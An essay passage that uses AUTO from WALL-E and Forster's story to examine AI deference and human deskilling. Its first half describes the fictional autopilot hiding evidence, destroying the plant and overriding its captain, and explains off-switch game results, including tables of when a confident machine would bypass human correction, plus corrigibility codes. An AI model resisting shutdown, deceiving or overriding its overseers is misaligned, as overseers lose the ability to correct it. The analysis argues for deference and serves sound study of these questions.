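A calculation with invented numbers shows how far AUTO's conduct is from ordinary caution. Suppose that before EVE's return, the chance that Earth had recovered was 2%, and that probes find a living plant on 40% of recovered Earths and 1% of dead ones, where something happened to sprout in a sheltered spot. Of 10,000 ships in the Axiom's position, 200 would have a recovered Earth and 9,800 a dead one. Probes would bring back a plant to 80 ships in the first group and 98 in the second. So 80 of the 178 ships with a plant, or about 45%, could safely go home.

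We can score a return to a living Earth as +100, a return to a dead one as -100 and staying in space as 0. AUTO can also send a reliable probe to survey Earth, which lowers the score by 5, and go back only if the probe finds Earth alive.

| Choice | Average score before the plant (2% chance) | Average score after the plant (45% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Return at once | -96 | about -10 |
| Send a reliable probe first | -3 | about +40 |
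| Stay in space | 0 | 0 |

On these numbers, AUTO's centuries of inaction were sensible. Before the plant turns up, staying put is the best choice, and even a survey isn't worthwhile. Afterwards, one seedling still isn't enough reason to turn the ship round, but AUTO should seek more information.

Making AUTO more fearful hardly changes this. If returning to a dead Earth scored -1,000, going back at once would score about -500, but sending the probe first would still score +40, because a ship with a reliable probe never returns to a dead Earth. The survey is worthwhile whenever the chance of a living Earth is above 5%. With a clue as strong as the plant, the survey would be a waste only if AUTO had put that chance below about 1 in 760 before the plant was found.

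AUTO might call the plant irrelevant for either of two reasons. It may put the chance that Earth is habitable at exactly zero, in which case no evidence can change its estimate, since zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Or it may have no interest in the state of Earth and care only whether anyone has cancelled the order not to return. In both cases, AUTO should investigate and tell the captain what it finds. Destroying the plant is no better than staying in space, and it also prevents anyone else from weighing the evidence.

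### Whose instructions should count

AUTO has some reason to keep obeying Forthright after his death. Forthright ran Buy n Large, which had come to own every company and government in the world, and in 2110 he presumably knew more about the state of Earth than anyone on the ships. A safety limit would also be useless if any captain could cancel it at will. But Forthright can no longer learn anything new, and because he kept the order secret, no later captain could question whether it still made sense.

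McCrea is alive and serving as captain. The ship also has a manual override, which suggests that its designers expected a captain to need to take over from the autopilot some day. Loyalty to its makers therefore doesn't settle whether AUTO should follow its order or yield to the captain, because they gave the order and also built the override.

McCrea isn't a model decision-maker, though. His job has rarely tested him (Stanton wanted him to seem unchallenged rather than unintelligent), and he takes everyone home on the evidence of one plant and EVE's recordings. He doesn't send a second probe either. On the scores above, his choice (-10) is worse than AUTO's (0).

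But those scores assume that staying in space is worth 0, and McCrea would dispute that. If life on the Axiom is worth -30 to the people living it, returning at once beats staying, although sending the probe first still beats both. So he and AUTO could agree about the odds and still disagree about what to do, because they value life on the ship differently, and sending a probe can't settle that.

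The passengers will bear the consequences of returning to Earth or staying away, but neither AUTO nor McCrea asks them what they want. A snap vote would not have meant much, because they seem content on the ship and had never heard that going home was possible. They would first have needed to know about the plant, Forthright's order not to return and the reason for it. AUTO should have told McCrea all of this, added its own estimate of the danger and then followed his decision. McCrea should have consulted the passengers before committing them to a landing. Forthright's warning would still have counted as evidence about the risk, but not as a command.

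### A machine that is unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, who used Forster's story to explain enfeeblement, has proposed a way to build machines that would not behave like AUTO. 80,000 Hours sums up the proposal in three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. At first it is uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

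Russell contrasts this with the usual way of building AI, in which designers fix an objective and the machine pursues it. If somebody shouts that the machine is destroying the world, it has no reason to stop, because the shout is not part of its objective.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Russell's *Human Compatible* illustrates the alternative with a machine that is told to make paperclips and starts turning its owner's dog into them. The owner yells and lunges for the off switch. A machine built on Russell's principles takes the lunge as evidence that it has misunderstood what its owner wants, so it holds still and lets him turn it off.

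An autopilot of this kind would treat Directive A113 as evidence, from 2110, that people did not want to land on a poisoned planet. It would treat McCrea's command to go home as newer evidence, from someone who has seen the plant. It would still have to decide how much weight to give each, but it could not dismiss the captain as irrelevant. AUTO, by contrast, treats him as an obstacle to its objective.

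### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist shutdown even if it doesn't fear it. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Similarly, AUTO can't keep the ship away from Earth once McCrea has turned it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) works out when a machine would leave its off switch alone.

The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is not sure how good its plan is for her. It can carry out the plan at once without asking her, announce the plan and wait, or switch itself off, which scores 0. If it waits, the human, who knows what the plan is worth to her, either lets the robot go ahead or switches it off, which also scores 0.

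Suppose AUTO plans to get rid of the plant and stay in space. The plan is worth +20 if the passengers want safety above all and -60 if they would rather go home, and AUTO thinks there is an 80% chance that they want safety. If it acts without asking, the average result is 16 minus 12, or +4. If it first asks somebody who knows what the passengers want, that person allows the plan when it is good and stops it, for a score of 0, when it is bad, so the average result is +16, which is 12 higher.

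Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad, even if the robot is highly confident in its plan.

The main assumption is that the human is at least roughly rational, so that her choice depends on what is good for her. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from her choice and would have no reason to wait for it. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger an off switch. The robot therefore has to weigh its own uncertainty against the chance that the human is mistaken. The table below makes this comparison for AUTO, assuming for simplicity that the person it asks is equally likely to err whether the plan is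 good or bad.

| AUTO's confidence that the passengers want safety | Score if it acts without asking | Score if it asks someone who never errs | Error rate above which it stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +4 | +16 | 43% |
| 95% | +16 | +19 | 14% |
| 99% | +19.2 | +19.8 | 3% |
| 100% | +20 | +20 | 0% |

At 80% confidence, AUTO should consult even a captain who is wrong 40% of the time. At 99%, it should bypass anyone who is wrong more than about 3% of the time, and if it is completely certain, it should bypass anyone who ever makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports the last case by proving that, with an imperfectly rational human, a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

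The assumption about rationality causes particular trouble on the Axiom, because Stanton designed the passengers as "big babies" and AUTO may see them much like the toddler in the car. The more helpless people become, the less reason such a machine has to defer to them. The services that make the passengers helpless could therefore weaken their claim to be obeyed, even though AUTO didn't help design those services.

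Making the machine as uncertain as possible wouldn't solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that overestimates its own uncertainty is less useful, and that the more actions it has to choose from, the more usefulness it loses. An autopilot that consulted McCrea about every small course correction would be safe, but it would save him little of the work of steering the ship.

### When the machine has finished learning

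The best-known objection to Russell's proposal is what the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the problem of fully updated deference. The machine defers to people because it expects to learn from them what they want. Once it has learned all it can, it has nothing to gain by waiting for their permission, and it may resist being turned off just when it has become most capable. If it still has doubts that no human could settle, it can average over the possibilities and act on the result.

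Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede part of this. In their game, the human's decision about the off switch is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. They write that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from those sources and then decide for itself.

A defender of the proposal can correctly reply that a machine that really knew what people wanted would do it, so nobody would need to switch it off. But this doesn't help with a machine that is confident and wrong. Slate Star Codex describes an example from Russell's book in which a robot gets excellent evidence that somebody values paperclips at 80 cents, when she actually values them at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot never considered that her preference might depend on the day, no amount of evidence will lead it to the truth.

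AUTO could easily make this kind of mistake. It has had seven centuries to observe the passengers, but they have only ever chosen among things the ship offers. AUTO might learn from their behaviour which drinks they like, but it can't learn much about whether they would rather live on Earth, because nobody has given them that choice. If it treated those centuries of data as complete, it would be nearly certain of what the passengers want, but it might still be wrong and would see no reason to ask them.

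Uncertainty is therefore a good reason for a machine to accept correction, but a machine can stop being uncertain. People need some protection that still works when the machine believes it knows best.

### Rules on accepting correction

One such protection is a rule that the machine must accept correction whatever it believes. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft the company published in September 2026 for the models it builds itself, ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. It must not use deception, collusion or any other means to stop authorised people or systems from reliably directing it, changing it or turning it off. The draft also bars models from hiding their reasoning, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models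 as industry weighs slowdown*.

Much of this wording resembles a passage in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026), which lists "loss of control" among the dangerous capabilities for which the company assesses its most advanced models. It defines the term as the ability to undermine human control through "adaptive, deceptive, or self-reinforcing mechanisms". Under a framework like that, which concerns what a model is able to do, Buy n Large would have had to ask before launch whether its autopilot could lock up the captain. The code concerns what a model is allowed to do, so the autopilot would have had orders not to lock him up.

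A rule like this has an advantage over Russell's proposal because it does not depend on what the machine thinks of the human. AUTO would have to let McCrea switch it off even if it regarded him as a toddler. The rule's weakness is that someone has to get the model to follow it. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when the draft was published, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft is therefore evidence of what the company wants from its models, not of how they behave.

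AUTO could also use the word "authorised" to defend itself, by saying that Forthright was authorised to command it and that McCrea has no authority to overrule him. A rule about accepting control therefore has to specify who holds that control now and what happens when that person dies. If Directive A113 had expired after ten years unless renewed, the question would have come up about seventy times before EVE found the plant.

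It would not have been enough for AUTO to accept shutdown. Earlier captains presumably had the same manual override as McCrea, but they had no reason to use it because AUTO kept the order secret from them. McCrea reaches for the override only because WALL-E got the plant out of the pod in time. The rule against deception would have helped him sooner, because AUTO would have had to admit to having the plant as soon as he found EVE's compartment empty.

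## Whether people lose abilities when a machine does the work

As they die in the tunnel, Kuno and Vashti weep for humanity, and most of all for "the sin against the body". Forster explains this as "the centuries of wrong against the muscles and the nerves", which people had excused with talk of evolution. An earlier scene shows the result on a small scale. As passengers board Vashti's air-ship, a man drops his copy of the Book. In his room the floor would lift it back to him, but the gangway can't. He feels the muscles of his arm to find out how they failed him, but doesn't pick the Book up. Somebody remarks that they will be late, and everyone goes on board, with Vashti treading on the pages.

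The passengers in *WALL-E* cannot get up when they fall out of their chairs. In an old recording, the head of Buy n Large warns that they may have lost a little bone from living in space, and recommends a few laps of the ship's jogging track, which Captain McCrea did not know existed.

In both works, people also regain abilities. Kuno paces the railway platform and exercises until he can climb out, and McCrea stands up when he has to. So the stories contain two claims, that people who let machines do everything lose abilities and that practice brings those abilities back. Researchers have begun to test the first claim but have hardly studied the second.

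### Fading skills, missing skills and giving up

Suppose a translator leaves her French to software for ten years and then struggles to recall words she used to know. A younger colleague, who has used the software since his first week, never learned them. A third translator still has excellent French but no longer bothers to try a sentence without the software. If each of them had to translate a page without it, all three might do badly.

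Their *unassisted performance*, or how well they do the task without the machine's help, would therefore not show what had happened to them. Researchers have to compare people with their earlier selves to find out whether a skill has faded, and with others who learned without the machine to find out whether they failed to learn it. They can detect a weakened will by how often people try at all. The remedies also differ. The first translator needs practice, the second needs lessons, and the third needs a reason to make the effort.

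The stories are mostly about abilities that people never had. The Axiom's passengers never learned to walk, because they have lived in chairs since infancy. Kuno says he has recaptured the meaning of "near" and "far", but he is learning it for the first time, because earlier generations lost it. The man on the gangway, however, could presumably have picked up the Book he dropped, since he had been carrying it.

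AI researchers have paid little attention to this. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for work on various risks. Of about 18,000 papers from 2025, ten dealt with threats to thinking or mental health, and the search found none on deskilling. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, but there is still so little AI research on the subject that most of the useful evidence comes from psychologists and doctors.

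### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

The best evidence that AI help can cause such effects comes from Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They ran three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited through a website that pays research participants. They randomly assigned participants to get AI help or work alone.

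In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, from one-step sums such as 5/6 − 1/3 to three-step problems. One group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve. The researchers had given it every problem and solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar disappeared for the last three problems. Participants knew from the instructions that some problems would come without AI, but not which ones. The control group did all 15 alone. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay did not depend on correct answers, so Liu and colleagues took skipping as a sign that a person had stopped trying.

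On the last three problems, people who had used AI solved 57% and skipped 20%. The controls solved 74% and skipped 11%.

This gap is probably too large. The analysis left out people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. Controls who couldn't do fractions would fall short of three, but equally weak people in the AI group could reach it by copying the AI's answers. As a result, the analysis lost 43 of the 163 controls and only 6 of the 191 people with AI. If all 49 had stayed in and solved none of the final problems, the averages would have been about 54% for the controls and 55% for the AI group, so the uneven exclusions could in principle account for the whole gap.

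To address this problem, the researchers ran a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone began with three easy problems and no help, and the researchers analysed only those who passed the attention check and solved at least one. This excluded similar shares of the two groups, 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the controls. This time the controls also had a sidebar, which showed solutions they had already seen. It disappeared at the same point as the AI, in case the disappearance itself put people off.

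The gap shrank, but people who had used AI still solved fewer of the final problems than the controls did, 71% against 77%. They also skipped more, 10% against 7%, though that difference could be due to chance. Among the 283 people who had got all three opening problems right, those who had used AI solved 78% and the controls solved 85%, so a larger share of weak participants in the AI group does not explain the result.

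In the third experiment, 201 people read pairs of short passages on subjects such as bus lanes and library fines, and chose how the writer of one would reply to the other. They answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three more alone. On those three, people who had used AI got 76% right and skipped 8%, while the others got 89% right and skipped 1%. An answer in under five seconds counted as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time. The difference remained when the researchers removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group, which left 83 people in each group.

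Fading is the least likely of the three explanations, because people don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. Missed practice is a better explanation. In the second experiment, the controls had just worked through eleven problems by themselves, and the first test problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, repeated one of them. People who had copied the AI's answer had seen that problem but had not worked it out.

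Giving up probably accounts for some of the gap as well. A skipped problem counts as unsolved, and in both fraction experiments the groups' skip rates differed by about half as much as their solve rates. But the AI group also did worse on the problems it attempted. It got 71% of those right in the first experiment and 79% in the second, while the controls got 83% of theirs right in both.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people give up. After watching a machine finish a problem in seconds, people may find ordinary effort unusually slow, and those who never struggle alone don't find out what they can manage. The experiments tested neither idea. Participants also had little reason to persist, since they could skip problems without penalty, and a student preparing for an exam might not give up so easily.

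At the end of the second experiment, 61% of the people in the AI group said they had mainly asked the AI for answers.

| Use of the AI | People | Solved alone at the end | Skipped at the end | Change in solve rate since the opening problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | down 11 points |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% | up 5 points |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% | up 11 points |
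| Controls, who had no AI | 277 | 77% | 7% | up 1 point |

People chose how to use the AI, so, as Liu and colleagues warn, comparing those who asked for answers with those who asked for hints may not show cause and effect. Tutoring systems that give hints therefore can't be assumed harmless on this evidence. The 37 people who left the AI alone are the clearest reason for caution. They had much the same experience as the controls, yet they solved 89% of the final problems, against 77% for the controls. An unused sidebar is unlikely to have improved their arithmetic. They were probably more able or more determined from the start, in ways that three easy problems couldn't reveal, and the people who asked for answers may have been less so. The six-point gap between the whole groups does rest on random assignment.

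Other studies suggest a similar effect. Liu and colleagues cite a study of programmers by Shen and Tamkin (2026) as part of the growing concern about deskilling, but note that its sample was small. They also describe a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, and another 2025 trial by Barcaui, in which undergraduates' results stayed lower after coursework with AI. Barcaui's trial matters because Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the AI away, so they can't say whether their participants would still have been behind the next day.

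### Colonoscopies without the machine

Researchers can only observe the loss of a skill in people who already have it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and on average they had nearly 28 years of experience. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

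Late in 2021 the clinics introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced the tool and the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the tool was introduced, when the doctors were still getting used to it.

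Before the AI tool arrived, doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The margin of error for this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. If the fall was real and due to the AI, for about one patient in 17 the doctors found no adenoma when they would have found one a few months earlier.

The evidence that AI caused it is weaker than those figures suggest. The days with AI were chosen partly at random, but the comparison of autumn with winter was not randomized. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the study's first period to 1,382 in its second. The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that an adjustment for age and sex doesn't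 capture. Margaret Zhou, a Stanford gastroenterologist, also points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect what they find.

Two of the study's figures add to the doubt. On days when the AI was running, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they found before it was introduced. Perhaps the tool made up for only part of what the doctors had lost. But a change in the patients would also lower the rates both with and without the AI, even if the doctors hadn't changed. The clinic that started with the highest rate, 39.7%, fell by 12.1 percentage points, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that large drops at the best clinics may partly reflect a return to normal after an unusually good period.

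Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any knowledge. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they had to decide without AI. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when an AI tool was helping to look for polyps. If they are right, the best-known study of deskilling is largely a study of attention, and the doctors' case is closer to that of the man on the gangway than to forgetting a language.

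For a time it was also the only study of its kind. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study and called it an early signal.

### Whether the skill comes back

The longest detailed follow-up comes from Norway, and one of its researchers, Yuichi Mori, had also worked on the Polish study. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp five millimetres or more across. This is a rougher measure than the Polish one, because doctors estimate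 the size by eye and nobody has to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

They found no significant loss and no lasting gain after the AI was removed. The table compares the two studies, but their measures differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Doctors | Before AI | Without AI, in a period when they also used it | After AI had gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced doctors (Budzyń and colleagues) | 28.4% | 22.4% | no data |
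| 6 experienced doctors (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | no data | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | no data | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the fall in detection among the Polish doctors may have been temporary, and that detection recovers once doctors stop using AI. The two studies are consistent with this, but they leave gaps. Nobody measured how well the Norwegian doctors did without AI during the months when they were using it, so we don't know whether they had lost any skill. The Polish study didn't follow its doctors after the AI was taken away. No group in either study is therefore known to have lost the skill and then regained it through practice, as Kuno regains his strength.

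The Norwegian result is also consistent with a modest lasting loss. The six experienced doctors started with a detection rate of 28.3%. Converting the margin of error into detection rates shows that their final rate could have been anywhere from roughly 23% to 31%. A fall to 23% would be nearly as large as the Polish one.

The table's comparison of the first and last phases cannot show whether AI slowed the learning of the seven less experienced doctors. Doctors in training usually improve, and about 17 months passed on average between the two phases, so these doctors might have ended up better than they began even if AI had slowed their learning. The researchers would have needed similar trainees who never used AI, and they had none. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. The AI did help this group while it was on, raising their rate to 39.5%, whereas the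 experienced doctors gained nothing from it.

Another study, by Okumura and colleagues, ran for three years. As Pedersen and colleagues describe it, detection without AI held steady after the tool was introduced. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster, and those who found few showed no significant change. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues are more careful, because doctors can improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill.

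The studies that followed people for longest found the least harm. This is somewhat reassuring about colonoscopy, but it may not apply to other kinds of help. The AI marks spots on a screen, but the doctor still steers the camera, examines the bowel and decides what to remove, and so uses most of the skill every day. A person who types "answer?" and copies the result uses almost no skill. Liu and colleagues' participants had that kind of help for about 15 minutes, while Vashti has had something like it all her life.

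### What calculators and writing displaced

People have always given up skills to tools, and they have often been better off for it. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that writing, numeracy and computers often led people to reorganise their mental work and specialise, without any general decline. They do not measure this, but it is hard to dispute in ordinary cases. For example, a surveyor who can no longer work out a square root by hand has lost a skill that neither he nor his clients have reason to miss.

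The surveyor's loss is harmless partly because he still knows what a square root is, when he needs one, and that the square root of 50 can't be 70. If he mistypes a number, he will probably notice. A ten-year-old who has only ever used the calculator may not. Liu and colleagues answer the calculator objection in a similar way, arguing that a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even if fractions seem like a job for a machine. The same calculator can therefore harm a child who never learned the skill without harming a surveyor who lost it only after it had helped him understand the math.

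A calculator also leaves its user to decide what to calculate. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the AI already had the question, so participants did not have to decide even that. Gutoreva and colleagues think this is how AI differs from earlier tools. It can explain, weigh evidence and recommend a course of action, which are the abilities people would use to check a tool's work. They conclude that the danger is "unstructured delegation", where people hand over judgment without settling what they will still do themselves, and that losing a skill need not be dangerous in itself.

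In the Polish clinics, colonoscopies with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than doctors had found on their own a few months before. Doctors' own skill at finding adenomas is therefore still needed, and any weakening of it is a real loss. If AI found every adenoma, that loss would matter little except when the machine broke down.

One weakness of the argument from reorganisation is that people can use it to excuse almost any loss. Vashti's contemporaries did this when they called the ruin of their bodies evolution. A fair test is to ask what people gained in exchange. People who came to rely on writing could follow longer arguments than anyone could hold in memory and learn from people they would never meet. Vashti's generation got lectures about other lectures in exchange for the use of their legs and eyes.

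### The captain stands up

A common criticism of *WALL-E* is that it presents fatness and disability as moral failures. Much in the film supports this criticism. Pixar's artists modelled the passengers on babies and, for their blubber, sea lions, and the passengers' size is a running joke. Their chairs are in effect excellent wheelchairs, but the film treats them as a trap. Stanton's metaphor for the passengers' recovery was learning to stand and grow up, which leaves no place for adults who cannot stand. In keeping with this metaphor, McCrea becomes an adult by getting to his feet, and *Also sprach Zarathustra* plays during his showdown with AUTO.

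Some reviewers took the passengers' bodies as a judgment. Kyle Smith of the *New York Post* described them as "a flabby mass of peabrained idiots" and thought Disney was insulting its own customers. Maura Judkis of *U.S. News & World Report* wondered whether seeing the passengers would make children want to play outside "to avoid a similar fate".

Stanton answered that he had been thinking of atrophy in space. That explains how the design began, but it is a weaker defense of the finished film, because the Axiom has gravity and Stanton came to blame the passengers' comfort instead. The recorded message still includes the warning about bone loss, mainly to set up the joke about the jogging track.

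The passengers in WALL-E did not choose their chairs over walking, since nobody taught them to walk or gave them a reason to learn, so calling them lazy doesn't fit the story. When McCrea finally has a reason to stand, he does so within minutes. John and Mary, the two passengers who meet WALL-E, take an interest in the ship as soon as something interrupts their screens. The film shows that the passengers lack practice, but it also uses their appearance for comedy.

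A similar objection applies to Forster. Kuno's motto, "Man is the measure", makes feet and hands the standard, which doesn't suit people whose feet or hands don't work. Forster describes the bodies of the Machine's people as "white pap" and expects readers to be disgusted.

Physical ability is also a poor guide to who is in control. A wheelchair user who decides where to go depends on a machine but directs it. An Axiom passenger with strong legs would still be carried along the blue line on the floor unless she thought to get out of her chair. Similarly, poor performance without a machine is evidence of harm only if the person could once do the task alone or would have learned to. A blind man may be unable to read his post without software that reads it aloud, but the software has not weakened him, because it replaced no ability he would otherwise have used.

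## Why people keep choosing help that weakens them

The man on the gangway in Forster's story notices that his arm has failed him, but he boards the air-ship anyway. People usually drop a service once they notice that it harms them, but the Machine will go on lifting things for him, so the discovery doesn't change what he wants that day.

People keep choosing help that weakens them largely because the help is useful at once, while the loss of skill comes later and gradually. The loss then makes the help more useful, because someone who has become worse at a task gains more by handing it over.

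### Five years of delegating

Suppose an insurance assessor writes reports that score 80 out of 100, and a machine writes reports that score 85. Her skill falls by 10% in every year that she doesn't use it. (The numbers are invented.) If she gives the machine all her reports, the comparison changes like this:

| Years of delegating | Her own score | Machine's score | What she gains by delegating |
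|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 85 | 5 |
| 1 | 72 | 85 | 13 |
| 2 | 65 | 85 | 20 |
| 3 | 58 | 85 | 27 |
| 4 | 52 | 85 | 33 |
| 5 | 47 | 85 | 38 |

Delegating gains her 5 points at the start and 38 five years later, although the machine hasn't improved. Every year she has compared two scores and picked the higher one, so no single decision looks like a mistake.

Suppose the machine's score slips to 60, perhaps because the supplier moves its customers to a cheaper version. When the assessor still scored 80, she would have taken the work back and done it better herself. Now that she scores 47, she keeps delegating, and she is right to, much as Forster's characters put up with a failing Machine because they have nothing better.

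She could have protected herself by writing some of the reports by hand. Suppose one in five is enough to keep her skill at 80. Her average score in a normal year is then 84 instead of 85. In a bad year, when the machine slips, she takes over all the reports and scores 80 rather than 60. From the third year on, when her unused skill would have dropped below 60, practising raises her average score over time if more than about one year in 21 is bad.

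If she waits five years before she starts, she loses about 7.5 points at first from the same practice, because by then she writes every fifth report at a standard of 47. She may also give up sooner, since Liu and colleagues found signs that people do so after even brief chatbot use.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends this kind of sacrifice. It proposes that systems which divide work between people and AI should give people some tasks that would otherwise go to a machine, even though this is slightly less efficient, so that people keep their skills.

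The loss may be much larger than one point, though. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, assume that skill settles in proportion to the share of work a person still does unaided. On that assumption, an analyst who uses AI for half her work ends up with half her potential skill, and our assessor, who does one report in five unaided, would end up with a fifth of hers. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and the answer probably varies a good deal between skills.

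Practice also looks less worthwhile as machines improve. If bad years become as rare as one in 50, the assessor's point a year is no longer worth it. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) mathematically models a firm deciding how far to keep its workers involved. In the model, failures are themselves a form of practice, because people work unaided while the AI is down. When failures become rarer, workers therefore need more deliberate involvement to stay at the same level, even though their skill seems less necessary.

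### Foreseeing the loss and accepting it

Caosun and Aral show that someone who foresees the whole decline may still choose it, so short-sightedness is not the only possible reason people keep choosing help that weakens them.

With the paper's illustrative settings and a tool of middling strength, the best plan is to give the tool about an eighth of the work. Output rises by 11% at once, then falls as skill declines, settling about 1.6% below where it started. A decision-maker who discounts the future at 10% a year still values the whole sequence about 1.6% more highly than never using the tool, because the years of higher output come first.

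A tool that is 50% stronger gives a different result. The worker loses more than a third of her skill, but output still settles about 5% higher than before. So losing skill doesn't always reduce output, even in a model built to study the danger.

Caosun and Aral treat this trade as an informed choice when workers make it for themselves. The "augmentation trap" of their title arises when the person choosing doesn't suffer the full loss. A manager judged on quarterly output cares less than the worker does about her skill in ten years, and he may ignore skill she could have taken to another employer. He will have her use the tool more than is good for her, and she can end up worse off than she would have been without it.

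In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) model a person without foresight who delegates more whenever the machine's results beat her own and less whenever hers are better. Her skill grows with practice and fades without it. In the long run, she almost always ends up either doing everything herself with great skill or delegating everything and having no skill left.

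Which outcome she reaches depends on how much she delegates at the start. Under the default settings, if she and the machine both score 0.5 out of 1, she keeps her skill only if she starts by delegating less than a third of her tasks. If both score 0.8, she has to start below a ninth. Better machines therefore leave less room for casual use, and two people who start by delegating slightly different amounts can end up with very different levels of skill.

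Huang and Vishnoi present this model as a guide to the shape of the process and have not calibrated it to real people. The long-run loss also depends on their assumption that anyone who keeps practising will approach a perfect score and so eventually overtake the machine. Where a machine is already better than any person could become, delegating everything does not reduce quality, and an objection to it needs some other basis.

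### Bad estimates and temptation

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied what people do with tasks so small that a chatbot can hardly help, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist. Across three studies with 2,691 participants, people expected far more from the help than they got. They predicted that AI would save them 56 seconds on an average task, but it saved about 7. On the easier versions of the tasks, it made them 10 seconds slower, mostly because typing or pasting the question took so long.

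The third study tested whether using the AI would correct this error. The researchers told some people to do two tasks with the AI and others to do two tasks alone, then let everyone choose whether to use it for two more. Those who had used the AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone would have been faster.

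So the loop can start before the machine has any advantage and before anyone has lost a skill. However, Yu and colleagues measured the effect immediately and acknowledge that it may be inertia. The participants also had little at stake. A carry-over of a few minutes is weak evidence about a five-year habit, but it counts against the hope that people will use AI less once they know it better.

Temptation can make the problem worse even for people who judge the machine correctly. Economists usually assume that an extra option can't hurt, since anyone who dislikes it can ignore it. Fudenberg and Levine drop that assumption in *Taking the Easy Way Out* (2026). They suppose that resisting an immediate reward takes effort, and that the effort grows faster than the reward.

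Suppose a junior researcher can do a quick project or a longer, more valuable one, with a 50% chance of success at either. An AI would raise that chance to 80%. In an example with their formula, the long project is worth 0.60 to her before the AI arrives and the quick one 0.50, so she chooses the long one. Once the AI is available, she has to resist the likely quick success it offers. Even if she never uses it, that lowers the value of the long project to 0.37 and the quick one to 0.45, so she switches to the quick one.

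If that is right, the assessor not only gets a lower score on her reports on the day she practices, but also has to resist using the machine, which is one click away. But under the same model, AI can also lead some people to learn. Some people stay unskilled because skill would surround them with quick rewards that are tiring to resist. AI offers quick rewards to the unskilled too, so it can remove that reason for staying unskilled.

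### Conversations that people rate highly

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often ordinary use of an AI assistant puts people's control of their own lives at risk. They looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, Claude models read and rated the conversations. In a check against human raters, more than 95% of the models' ratings fell within one step on a four-step scale.

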